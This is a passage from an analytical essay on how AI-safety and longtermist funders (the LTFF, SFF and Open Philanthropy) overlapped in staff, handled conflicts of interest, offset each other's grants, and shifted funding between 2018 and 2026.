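|---|---|---|
| Nick Beckstead | Managed the LTFF in 2017 and 2018, advised it in 2020 | Programme officer at Open Philanthropy |
| Helen Toner | LTFF manager from 2018 | Earlier worked at Open Philanthropy |
| Asya Bergal | LTFF manager from June 2020, chair from February 2021 | Joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021 |
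| Oliver Habryka | LTFF manager from 2018, SFF recommender in at least three rounds | Ran LessWrong, later Lightcone |
| Andrew Critch | Founded BERI, advised Tallinn on grants, SFF recommender in late 2019 | Earlier a MIRI researcher and a co-founder of CFAR |

The LTFF supported BERI four months before Open Philanthropy did. This is one of the better examples of a smaller fund acting first, but Beckstead, who made the decision for the LTFF, already worked for Open Philanthropy, which weakens the example. Beckstead knew Critch and believed Critch could make BERI work.

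Bergal's case is different because she had been at the LTFF for ten months before she joined Open Philanthropy. Beckstead's grants, plus those in the two reports covering the rest of 2021 after Bergal changed jobs, total about $4 million. An Open Philanthropy employee was therefore in charge of the fund for 45% of the roughly $9 million it gave away by the end of 2021.

The person in charge had much less control over grants in 2021 than in 2018, when Beckstead chose the recipients alone. Bergal recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that the chair had originally been just another manager who also assigned applications. Bergal evaluated grants worth about 31% of the money in those two reports, and colleagues who didn't work for Open Philanthropy evaluated most of the rest.

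The grants are a better test of whether Bergal's new job mattered. In Beckstead's July 2018 round, all the money went to Open Philanthropy grantees. Under the managers who followed, about 17% did up to April 2021. In the July 2021 report, the first after Bergal joined Open Philanthropy, at least 21% went to recipients Open Philanthropy had also funded, with $177,000 going to GovAI and $27,645 to Andrei Alexandru. The true share may be somewhat higher, but having an Open Philanthropy employee as chair clearly didn't bring back the overlap of 2018. Open applications and a team of managers seem to have mattered more than the chair's employer.

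The two funders also influenced each other in subtler ways. In explaining the GovAI grant, Bergal mentioned that GovAI's work had informed the thinking of Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy. She also wrote that reading the LTFF's applications had helped her see what Open Philanthropy might fund, and that working at the LTFF had led her to push her Open Philanthropy team to make grants faster and to look into some areas sooner. Some of the similarity between the two funders may therefore have come from the LTFF changing Open Philanthropy.

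Habryka had roles at both smaller funds. In SFF's round of late 2021, when he was one of six recommenders, Tallinn and the Casey foundation gave $1,417,000 to the LTFF and $880,000 to Lightcone. He helped run the LTFF and led Lightcone, which together received 24% of the round's money. SFF's announcement doesn't mention a conflict-of-interest rule, so it isn't clear whether he could evaluate either application. The other five recommenders may have wanted both grants anyway, but a procedure designed to fund whatever one recommender is excited about needs a stricter rule on conflicts than one that averages everybody's opinion.

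In the last round of 2019, the named recommenders were Critch, Habryka, Alex Zhu, Alex Flint and Eric Rogstad. Habryka and Zhu also chose grants for the LTFF that year. Critch was also likely to keep advising Tallinn independently, according to *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*.

BERI's two largest known grantees apart from SFF were CFAR and MIRI, both places where Critch had worked. In early 2021, Tallinn gave $898,000 through SFF, 9% of that round, for Critch's research at Berkeley. There is no sign that Critch took part in that decision, and the work may well have deserved the money. But Tallinn had known him for years as an adviser, and a stranger with an equally good proposal would have been at a large disadvantage.

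These connections don't fully explain where the money went, because Open Philanthropy, where Critch had no such role, also gave millions to MIRI and CFAR and helped launch CHAI.

### Conflicts of interest

Connections like these were common enough that the LTFF's managers needed rules for them. Habryka wrote the *Draft of a COI policy for the Long Term Future Fund* (2020) with help from other managers and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He expected a significant fraction of grants to go to people or organisations the managers already knew, so the draft relied mostly on disclosure.

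| Relationship to the applicant | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| Close relative, or romantic partner within the past year | The manager sits out the decision |
| Housemate | Public disclosure if the manager votes and the fund makes the grant |
| Close friend, seen for about four hours a month one-to-one or in small groups | Disclosure |
| Collaborator on a project worth at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours of work | Disclosure |
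| Ordinary friend | Nothing |

The Centre for Effective Altruism was drafting separate rules to stop managers from proposing grants to their own employers. If those rules had applied in April 2019, Habryka could not have recommended $150,000 for CFAR, which was technically his employer.

Several readers thought the policy was too lax. One wanted managers to abstain from decisions about applicants who were close friends or current collaborators, and to disclose ordinary friendships. Another pointed out that a manager who doesn't vote can still share what they know about an applicant, and that the other managers would then have to investigate more carefully.

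Habryka replied that recusal rarely works. Usually only one or two managers knew enough to judge an application, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The whole team could spend at most about an hour on each grant. If the one expert manager stepped aside, the others would either reject a good project or take the expert's word for it, and their votes would mostly reflect how much they trusted the expert. He preferred to let the expert vote, perhaps with less weight, and to ask for more references.

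He also argued that Open Philanthropy's staff had worked closely with people who later started the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and that these staff were the best informed about whether to fund it. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* covers grants, gifts and personal investments, but by 2020 the organisation no longer disclosed most conflicts publicly. One reader said this had made them trust its grants significantly less. The reader thought the LTFF had even more reason to be open, because Open Philanthropy advised a few donors who could ask it anything, while the LTFF's donors could rely only on what it published.

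Habryka was probably right that the fund would have missed some good grants if managers had sat out decisions. But his argument also shows that a decision by five managers often depended on what one of them knew. This put applicants whom no manager knew at a disadvantage, along with donors who hoped that five people had checked each grant.

EA Funds later reversed both of Habryka's choices in an interim policy. Managers with a conflict of interest would normally stay out of the discussion and the vote, and they no longer had to disclose the conflict publicly. Recusal makes biased decisions less likely, but the lack of public disclosure makes it harder for outsiders to know how common conflicts are.

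### Open Philanthropy's use of outside judgement

Open Philanthropy also worried about relying too much on its own staff's judgement. It set some of its largest grants by averaging a committee's opinions, and a year earlier it had tried giving someone else the money to spend.

In March 2018 Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism for a new fund run by Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who already advised Open Philanthropy. According to *Centre for Effective Altruism — New Discretionary Fund*, Open Philanthropy thought Shulman could spend a first $5 million better than it could spend its own last $5 million.

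Giving Shulman the money made sense as long as his best ideas were better than the weakest grants Open Philanthropy's staff would otherwise make. Suppose the staff's grants do between 3 and 10 units of good per dollar, and Shulman's best ideas do 4. Moving money from the weakest grants to his ideas is then an improvement, even if most of the staff's grants are better than his. When a funder has more to spend, its last grants are likely to be weaker, so it gains more from letting somebody else look for ideas.

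Shulman had suggested he might fund research on when transformative AI would arrive, better forecasts of progress in medicine and biotechnology, or studies of what quantum computers would do for chemistry. He could decide for himself whether to make these grants. He also belonged to a programme Open Philanthropy was trying out for "external investigators", who could find and recommend grants but had to take them through its usual discussions with decision-makers.

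By the end of 2018 the LTFF had given away about $1 million in total, and Shulman's fund was nearly five times as large. Open Philanthropy had therefore entrusted more money to one adviser's discretion than individual donors had entrusted to the main public alternative. But it chose Shulman because it knew his judgement well from his work as an adviser, so his fund was more likely to support projects that Open Philanthropy's staff had missed than projects they disliked.

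### Whether similar people made similar mistakes

A group of evaluators can be less useful than its size suggests if its members tend to be wrong about the same things. Suppose n evaluators are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Averaging their estimates is then only as accurate as averaging those of a smaller number of fully independent people:

N = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

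Six evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are as informative as three independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, they are only as informative as 1.7, and even a hundred would be slightly less informative than two. At that level, adding another evaluator from the same circle of friends helps very little, though someone from outside it could help a lot.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for the LTFF or SFF. There is some evidence that both drew their evaluators from a small group. EA Funds appointed one set of managers through private nominations, and a reader of *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* asked for public applications in future because nominations would miss suitable people without connections. A former LTFF manager, commenting on Bergal's reflections, said they had not returned to the fund partly because they were sceptical about moving money "primarily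 within existing social circles" with little supervision, and they thought the fund had recruited from too narrow a pool.

In 2023, a reader with experience in how diseases spread through the air made a more specific complaint. The reader was stunned by how little expertise effective altruists had in the subject, given their attention to pandemics, and thought they preferred advice from people who shared their values. When one of the fund's managers asked for examples of bad grants, or of good applications the fund had rejected, the reader offered to discuss them privately. The complaint is plausible but hard to check without public examples.

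The Long-Term Future Fund's managers also disagreed with each other about funding independent researchers. In the fund's December 2020 question session, Adam Gleave said it was hard to do great research alone, and he wanted a compelling reason why an independent researcher couldn't join an organisation. Other managers were more worried about bad incentives in established organisations, especially universities, and more willing to pay people to work alone. When a reader pointed out that AI safety had too few entry-level jobs for everyone who could do them well, Bergal agreed and said this was one reason to fund independent work. Gleave still didn't want a large fraction of the field to work alone long term.

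This was a real disagreement about one of the LTFF's main kinds of grant. The manager who soon joined Open Philanthropy took the more adventurous side. Zvi and the other SFF recommenders disagreed at least as strongly in late 2021, and Open Philanthropy's own advisers disagreed about MIRI.

The evaluators' frequent disagreements about applications are good evidence that they weren't following orders from Open Philanthropy, but much weaker evidence that they had no shared blind spots. None of these disagreements was about whether preventing an AI catastrophe should be the priority, or whether experts from outside the movement would have chosen different projects.

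### The plan to separate EA Funds from Open Philanthropy

In 2023, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy decided they had become too closely connected. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, publicly described the connections.

Bergal was chairing the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy. Max Daniel, who had joined Open Philanthropy only in November 2022, was also working there while chairing the LTFF's sister fund for effective altruism infrastructure. Both reported there to Claire Zabel, who was also on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and met Parikh regularly to advise him. Over the previous year, Open Philanthropy had supplied a substantial part of both funds' budgets and all of EA Funds' operating budget, which Parikh put at about $700,000 a year.

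Parikh hoped a separation would bring more perspectives into grantmaking and make small projects less dependent on a single funder. He also thought people might become more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and that EA Funds would feel less beholden to it and freer to try things Open Philanthropy found unpromising. The timing was related to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, which ended the FTX Future Fund, another large longtermist funder, and left Open Philanthropy more dominant.

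The two chairs agreed to step down, and Parikh would meet a different board member. For six months, Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grants with $2 for every $1 that other people gave to either fund, up to $3.5 million per fund. Zabel said the match was meant to strengthen the judgement of donors outside Open Philanthropy. It therefore excluded anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than about $20 million a year to the wider field. Tallinn might not have qualified, since he had given $18.4 million through SFF alone in 2021.

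The plan would have given the LTFF more freedom to choose its grants, but the fund would still have depended on Open Philanthropy's money. With a two-for-one match, Open Philanthropy still pays two thirds of the total, so the effective number of donors can't exceed 2.25. Parikh thought the LTFF could use $1 million a month but expected only about $120,000 a month from the public before matching.

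Some readers doubted that the plan would change much. One pointed out that the likely ban on also working for Open Philanthropy covered only chairs, so ordinary managers could still work there. A longtime donor had come to see both funds as "a slush fund" for Open Philanthropy's friends, but later added that this might be out of date or unfair to the LTFF. Parikh didn't intend to choose grants simply because Open Philanthropy would reject them, though he expected some decisions to differ.

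The plan is good evidence that people on both sides saw the connection as a problem by 2023. It is weaker evidence about the years before 2021, because the shared chair, Zabel's supervision and most of Open Philanthropy's money came later. From late 2018 until Bergal joined Open Philanthropy, the LTFF was more independent than in 2023, although Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and Beckstead still advised the fund.

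Zabel also wrote that the funds had historically supported projects that Open Philanthropy "often thought seemed valuable but didn't encounter" itself. If she was right, much of the difference between the LTFF's grants and Open Philanthropy's arose because the two funders heard about different projects. Since people had moved between the two, one would expect them to think similarly about which projects were good.

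Other donors gave the LTFF at least $1.75 million in about four months, enough to use up its full $3.5 million match by December 21, 2023. Parikh had expected $720,000 in six months. By the same date, the infrastructure fund had claimed only $1.3 million of its match. EA Funds has since decided to close the LTFF, and one of its managers explains in *Closing the LTFF* that many other grantmakers now fund the kinds of work the LTFF once funded almost alone.

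## Whether the funders filled gaps or moved together

A $200,000 grant may leave a charity with $200,000 more than it would otherwise have had, or with no extra money at all, depending on how its other donors react. If a larger donor gives less because a small funder gave more, the larger donor is *offsetting* the small funder's grant, which people in this field often call "funging".

### What a charity gains from a second funder

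Suppose a charity needs $1 million for the year, and a small funder is deciding whether to give it $200,000. A large funder that also supports the charity might follow any of these rules.

| Large funder's rule | Charity's income without the small grant | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives $500,000 whatever others do | $500,000 | $700,000 | $200,000 |
| Gives half of whatever is missing | $500,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 |
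| Gives all of whatever is missing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Matches other donors, who have already given $300,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |

If g is the small grant and r is the amount by which the large funder cuts its own grant for each dollar the small funder gives, then:

charity's gain = g (1 − r)

The four rows have r equal to 0, 0.5, 1 and −1. "We cover half the budget" could describe the first row or the last, and the charity gains twice as much in the last. Open Philanthropy's target of about half of MIRI's budget has the same ambiguity, because it could be a fixed sum based on what MIRI planned to spend or a match based on what MIRI raised.

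When r is 1, the large funder keeps $200,000 and spends it on something else, so the small funder has in effect paid for the large funder's next-best grant. If a dollar does 5 units of good at the charity and 4 units at the next-best grant, the small funder achieves 4 units per dollar instead of 5. This loss is small if the small funder shares the large funder's priorities, but serious if it thinks the large funder's other grants are worthless.

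Offsetting also gives donors a reason to wait. The team behind LessWrong, which runs a platform for donors called Lightcone Commons, compares charity with investment. Investors want to be first into a good company, while donors to a good charity would prefer to come last, because they can then keep their money for causes that only they care about. On the platform, donors who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Donors giving $30 million and $10 million would pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a $400,000 project. This rule splits the cost more fairly but doesn't increase the grant, since the project gets $400,000 whether or not the second donor joins.

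The four funders are not known to have had a shared rule like this before 2022. The LTFF did negotiate one for a single recipient, David Krueger's group at Cambridge, arranging to recover up to $120,000 if SFF also supported the group.

### Who gave first, and what the others did next

| Recipient | Open Philanthropy's known grants | Listed grants from the LTFF and SFF |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | May 2018 and January 2020 | LTFF: $10,000 in November 2018, $50,000 in April 2019. SFF: $250,000 in late 2019, $542,000 in late 2021 |
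| 80,000 Hours | Before July 2018; $4.25m in May and June 2022 | LTFF: $91,450 in July 2018 and a further grant in March 2020. SFF: at least $320,000 in 2019, $180,000 in early 2020 |
| AI Impacts | $364,893 in June 2022 | LTFF: $75,000 in July 2020. SFF: at least $70,000 in late 2019, $60,000 in early 2020, $303,000 in early 2021 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Helped launch it; through BERI, $705,000 in November 2019 and $1,126,160 in February 2022 | SFF: $779,000 in late 2020 and, through BERI, $498,000 in late 2021 |
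| Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) | None known before 2022 | SFF: $1,218,000 in late 2021 |

*The table leaves out grants to individual researchers at these organisations and may miss some others.*

The grants for CHAI are the best test of whether Open Philanthropy cut its support when others gave. In late 2021, Tallinn gave $248,000 and Jed McCaleb $250,000 for BERI's work with CHAI. A few months later, Open Philanthropy gave BERI 60% more for the same collaboration than it had given in 2019. If Open Philanthropy had only been filling the gap left by other funders, it should have given less than in 2019, unless CHAI's needs had grown by more than $498,000. CHAI's needs may have grown that much, and Open Philanthropy's two grants may cover different lengths of time, but nothing here suggests that SFF's money replaced Open Philanthropy's.

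Open Philanthropy also funded Ought before the smaller funders did and continued for a while after they joined. The LTFF kept its first grant to $10,000 because it thought Ought had more trouble hiring people than raising money. More money would have achieved little at that point, whatever Open Philanthropy did. The LTFF made its second grant, of $50,000, partly to widen Ought's donor base. That reason holds even if Open Philanthropy would have cut its next grant by the same amount, because Ought would have had the same income but depended slightly less on its largest donors.

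Open Philanthropy renewed its support for Ought in January 2020, within weeks of SFF's $250,000 grant, so that grant did not deter Open Philanthropy from giving. SFF's larger grant in late 2021 looks more like filling a gap, because Open Philanthropy had listed no new grants to Ought in almost two years, though Ought may still have been spending the earlier money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) seems to have stopped supporting 80,000 Hours. In the third quarter of 2019, SFF gave it $280,000, nearly a third of the whole round. SFF lists two more rounds of support, then nothing for the rest of the period, even though its budget grew more than fivefold between early 2020 and early 2021. Open Philanthropy gave 80,000 Hours $4.25 million in the spring and summer of 2022. SFF's evaluators may have decided to leave 80,000 Hours to the larger funder, or 80,000 Hours may have stopped applying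 because it no longer needed the money.

The smaller funders gave AI Impacts at least $508,000 before Open Philanthropy's grant of June 2022, so they seem to have supported the project until Open Philanthropy was ready to fund it. But an earlier Open Philanthropy grant would be easy to miss, because MIRI received money on AI Impacts' behalf.

CLR, which studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on an enormous scale, received 13% of SFF's late 2021 round. Of the five, it is the strongest candidate for a gap that a smaller funder filled alone. The same caution about names applies, because SFF's money for CLR went to the Effective Altruism Foundation, which Open Philanthropy could have supported without mentioning CLR.

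Open Philanthropy gave first in three of the five cases. The records don't show it ending its support because a smaller funder had started giving, although five recipients are too few to estimate r. A proper estimate would require knowing how much Open Philanthropy planned to give before it learned what the others were giving, and funders rarely publish that.

### What grantmakers said about dividing the work

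Funders sometimes divided costs by subject. In April 2019 the LTFF agreed to support two years of research by Lucius Caviola at Harvard on the psychology of effective altruism and longtermism. It split the cost with its sister fund, the EA Meta Fund, because the effective altruism half of the research suited the Meta Fund better. Neither fund would necessarily have paid the full cost, so this differs from a case where two funders want the same project and one steps aside.

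Habryka hoped that other funders would take over established organisations from the LTFF, but this required another funder to be ready to do so. Asya Bergal warned that an LTFF grant did not make an Open Philanthropy grant more likely, which suggests there was no formal handover between the two, even while she worked for both.

Support for AI Safety Support, an organisation that helps people enter the field, may have passed informally from SFF to Open Philanthropy. SFF recommended $200,000 for it in early 2021. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave it $1,538,000 to run a training programme for alignment researchers. But the second grant was for a particular programme, so Open Philanthropy may have been choosing a convenient host more than continuing SFF's general support.

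The LTFF's managers were still arguing about the division of labour long after 2021. One recalled serious talks in January 2022 about closing the fund and having another organisation take over its main functions, such as making small grants all year round. Nearly three years later, the fund was still open and many of the proposed replacements had never appeared. This manager thought the LTFF should support, rather than compete with, new organisations that took over parts of its work. A reader wondered whether the LTFF should leave early-career grants to Open Philanthropy altogether and concentrate on what Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund, or on work where the LTFF had an advantage, such as speed.

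The reader's plan would have reduced duplication, but it depended on Open Philanthropy funding everyone the LTFF stopped funding. The manager's recollection is a good reason to doubt that it would have. If each funder leaves an applicant to the other, the applicant gets nothing, which is worse than two funders duplicating the work of checking an application.

Funders can coordinate more easily when they share a donor. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran a round at the same time as Lightspeed Grants, a programme that used software from the LessWrong team. According to SFF, the two had similar applicants but different evaluators, and Tallinn was the largest donor to both. Where their grants overlapped, SFF counted the shared money as Lightspeed's recommendation, so a recipient that impressed both sets of evaluators didn't simply receive the sum of the two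 amounts.

### Open Philanthropy's money for EA Funds in 2022

In February 2022 Open Philanthropy gave EA Funds $7.783 million for its managers to regrant to recipients of their choice. The LTFF's share was probably $2.583 million, which leaves exactly $5.2 million, presumably for the EA Infrastructure Fund.

The LTFF's share of Open Philanthropy's money is the best hint of full offsetting in these records, because it and Tallinn's late 2021 grant add up to exactly $4 million. If that was a target and Open Philanthropy filled whatever remained, each extra dollar from Tallinn would have saved Open Philanthropy a dollar and left the LTFF with the same total. But a round total could also come from an agreement to share the cost, so it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy would have paid the full $4 million alone. The infrastructure fund's total was less round, at $5.899 million, with $699,000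 from Tallinn and $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

The grant also suggests that the LTFF had not generally been funding work that Open Philanthropy disliked. Open Philanthropy had years of the LTFF's published decisions to look at, including the ones about fan fiction and community spaces, and still gave the fund millions of dollars. That August it also paid $573,000 towards EA Funds' operating costs, and in September it gave the infrastructure fund another $4.929 million to regrant, bringing the year's total to $13.3 million. Open Philanthropy may have disliked some of the grants, but it would hardly have given the managers more money to regrant if it thought their judgement was consistently bad.

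The regranting gave a second set of evaluators control over some of Open Philanthropy's money, so an applicant whom a programme officer had overlooked could now get that money through the LTFF. If Moskovitz and Tuna had stopped giving, however, both routes would have lost funding at the same time.

### Whether grantees had reason to defer

Critics of this concentration worried that grantees might not speak freely. In 2023, Caleb Parikh hoped that separating EA Funds from Open Philanthropy would make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, which implies that some were holding back.

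The worry is reasonable given how much more other donors would have to give to replace a main funder. If a funder that provides a share s of a charity's budget leaves, the other donors must multiply their giving by 1 / (1 − s) to keep the budget the same. They must give twice as much if the share was 50%, two and a half times as much if it was 60% (Open Philanthropy's expected share of MIRI's budget for 2020 and 2021), and five times as much if it was 80%. The director of a charity that depends this heavily on one funder would think carefully before criticising it in public.

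The LTFF manager who described the 2022 talks similarly argued that researchers who hope to work at an AI company may be slower to criticise it, so someone else should pay for safety research outside these companies. The same reasoning applies to a dominant charitable funder. Lightcone Commons complains that funders often police whom their grantees associate with because they care more about good publicity than about results.

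Moskovitz answered some of these criticisms on the Effective Altruism Forum. He asked people to distinguish Open Philanthropy from its staff, many of whom disagreed with him and wanted to keep working with the people he was criticising. As far as he knew, nobody had lost a job over it. He also objected to conduct that he thought rationalists' norms allowed. He accepted that he couldn't choose the effective altruism community's norms, but wrote that "I can control whether I fuel it".

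The reply about norms is fair, since nobody is entitled to Moskovitz's money. But it does little to reassure grantees, because it means a charity could lose funding over its social norms even if its work was good. The point about the staff helps more in interpreting the earlier records. If staff and donor disagreed, a missing grant might reflect either the staff's judgement of the work or the donor's unwillingness to pay for it.

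It is much harder to show that grantees deferred, because people who keep quiet leave no record and public complaints come from those least affected.

### What the smaller funders replaced after 2024

Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas in 2024 tests whether the smaller funders could step in when the largest donor left. The rationality community was one of those areas. The full list was unclear even to people close to the funders. In a public discussion of the LTFF, one participant guessed that Good Ventures would no longer pay for:

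- community building for rationalists
- research on digital sentience, meaning whether software could have experiences
- high-school programmes such as the Atlas Fellowship
- campaigns to pause or stop AI development
- a right-leaning think tank on AI
- the prediction site Manifold Markets
- the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research
- copies of the *Harry Potter* fan fiction for promising people

Other participants mostly agreed but pointed out that the change was recent. Open Philanthropy had given the Atlas Fellowship $6.8 million in 2022 alone. The list is therefore a poor guide to what Open Philanthropy avoided before 2022, even though many of its items sound like the smaller funders' grants.

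If Tallinn had filled the gap, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) total should have risen in 2024. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the fund's later notices give the amounts.

| Year | SFF total |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $18.1m |
| 2023 | $42.3m, including $9.6m through Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | $24.0m |
| 2025 | $34.9m |

The total fell by 43% in the year of the withdrawal, or by 27% if the 2023 figure excludes Lightspeed. It rose in 2025 but stayed below its 2023 level. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), Tallinn was the only donor in the main 2024 round. He was the only donor again in 2025. His giving evidently didn't offset changes in Good Ventures' giving.

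Grants to individual organisations show a similar pattern. In 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded Lightcone $4.5 million over two years, or $2.25 million a year. In 2025 SFF listed $661,000 for Lightcone and a further $650,000 that was probably a matching pledge, payable only if other people gave too. That was 29% of Open Philanthropy's earlier yearly amount without the second sum, and 58% with all of it. Even these percentages overstate how much of Open Philanthropy's funding was replaced, because Tallinn had already given Lightcone $1 million through SFF in late 2022, when Open Philanthropy was still paying, so the increase by 2025 was at most about $300,000.

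Other rationality organisations got less. FABRIC, which runs the summer programme ESPR, received $10,000 and a probable pledge of $75,000 in 2025. Open Philanthropy had given ESPR $4.715 million in 2022. CFAR received $1.2 million in early 2021, but it does not appear on SFF's 2025 list and received $5,000 in 2026. It may have wanted less money, because its activities had changed a lot since it ran regular workshops.

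The LTFF was too small to do much more. After the withdrawal, its manager argued that a well-funded LTFF could fund some of the work Good Ventures had dropped, and that it needed well over $1 million a year for all its work. A million dollars would pay about ten people for a year, or cover less than half of what Open Philanthropy had been giving Lightcone each year.

Tallinn's evaluators thought more was worth funding than he paid for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond his level of funding, which SFF hoped other donors would fund. SFF published a similar list in 2024. Such a list is useful to donors worried about offsetting, because Tallinn has already decided how much to give, so their money is unlikely to replace his.

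SFF went further in 2025 by introducing matching pledges. Under a two-to-one pledge, Tallinn gives $200,000 for every $100,000 from a new donor, up to a limit. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists the aims as widening the range of funders, encouraging donors who want to give more, and making grantees more independent. A pledge serves those aims only if the grantee can find new donors. Otherwise, the grantee receives only the smaller unconditional grant.

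Lightcone was still running LessWrong and its Berkeley venue, Lighthaven, in 2026, so it must have found other money or spent less.

### Moskovitz joins Tallinn in 2026

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited applications for 2026, it named only Tallinn as the donor and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all of that year's rounds. By the time it published the results of the main round, Moskovitz had joined, and the fund expected that round to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its earlier estimate of $14 million to $28 million. The fund doesn't explain on its homepage how Moskovitz came to take part. Based on the dates, most applicants probably thought Tallinn was the only donor when they applied.

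The listed grants total $29.0 million from Moskovitz and $34.1 million from Tallinn, if the probable matching pledges count as Tallinn's. Tallinn had given about as much the year before without Moskovitz ($34.9 million), so Moskovitz's money added to the round as a whole rather than replacing Tallinn's.

For particular recipients it was sometimes a replacement.

| Recipient | Tallinn, 2025 | Tallinn, 2026 | Moskovitz, 2026 | Change in total |
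|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $65,000 | $435,000 | −$93,000 |
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $104,000 | $771,000 | −$44,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 | $9,000 | $198,000 | +$5,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $200,000 | $207,000 | $155,000 | +$162,000 |
| ALLFED | $30,000 | $111,000 | $562,000 | +$643,000 |
| Lightcone | $1,311,000 | $671,000 | $3,011,000 | +$2,371,000 |

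*Selected recipients. Tallinn's figures include probable matching pledges.*

The first three recipients got a total of $1.4 million from Moskovitz, while Tallinn's support for them fell by $1.5 million. The S-Process would produce this pattern if the evaluators Moskovitz trusted had already given these groups enough. Tallinn's money would then go to the next projects on his own evaluators' lists. Atlas Computing may have been one of the beneficiaries, since it received $2.05 million from Tallinn in 2026 and nothing through SFF in 2025. The evaluators' opinions and the groups' requests could also have changed between the two years, so the table can't prove that one donor's grant caused the other's cut.

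CLR shows that this didn't happen everywhere. Tallinn's grant barely changed, and almost all of Moskovitz's was extra.

There is a good case that Moskovitz was adopting the smaller funder's judgement. He gave to 70 of the 115 listed entries and to none that Tallinn left out. Tallinn's evaluators had picked Eisenstat and Payor a year earlier. Moskovitz's largest grant went to Lightcone, two years after Good Ventures withdrew from the rationality community. He also gave $480,000 to PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and $785,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Together these grants match three of the eight items the participant in the LTFF discussion thought Good Ventures would refuse.

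He may have changed his mind, or he may have been more comfortable with SFF's evaluators choosing such projects than with his foundation's staff choosing them. In earlier rounds, donors could adjust the S-Process's results at the end. If that was still true, he could have removed Lightcone but chose not to.

Moskovitz divided his money differently from Tallinn, though. Dovetail, an agent foundations group, got $1 million from Moskovitz and $19,000 from Tallinn. The Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation got $1.168 million from Moskovitz and $1,000 from Tallinn, plus a pledge. Moskovitz gave nothing through SFF to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which got $552,000 from Tallinn. He may again have left a grantee to another funder, since Open Philanthropy had funded the centre for years.

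It also matters whose judgement he was adopting. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, both of MIRI, among the previous year's evaluators. MIRI received half of that year's Eisenstat grant on the group's behalf. When a second large donor follows such a recommendation, the group's funding becomes more secure, but people outside this circle may still not have looked at its work.

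The new arrangement made SFF less dependent on one donor. Its effective number of donors, calculated as before, rose from 1 in 2025 to about 2. But most of the groups in the table had exchanged one dominant donor for another. Moskovitz supplied 87% of the Eisenstat Research Program's listed money, 96% of Payor's and 82% of Lightcone's. Lightcone again relied on Moskovitz, whose foundation had withdrawn in 2024, though Tallinn remained a possible funder if Moskovitz withdrew again.

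Tallinn and Moskovitz might also have to cut back at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that both men's wealth was heavily exposed to AI companies, and asked how likely those companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on the draft reported an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another thought the loss of funding might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had stalled.
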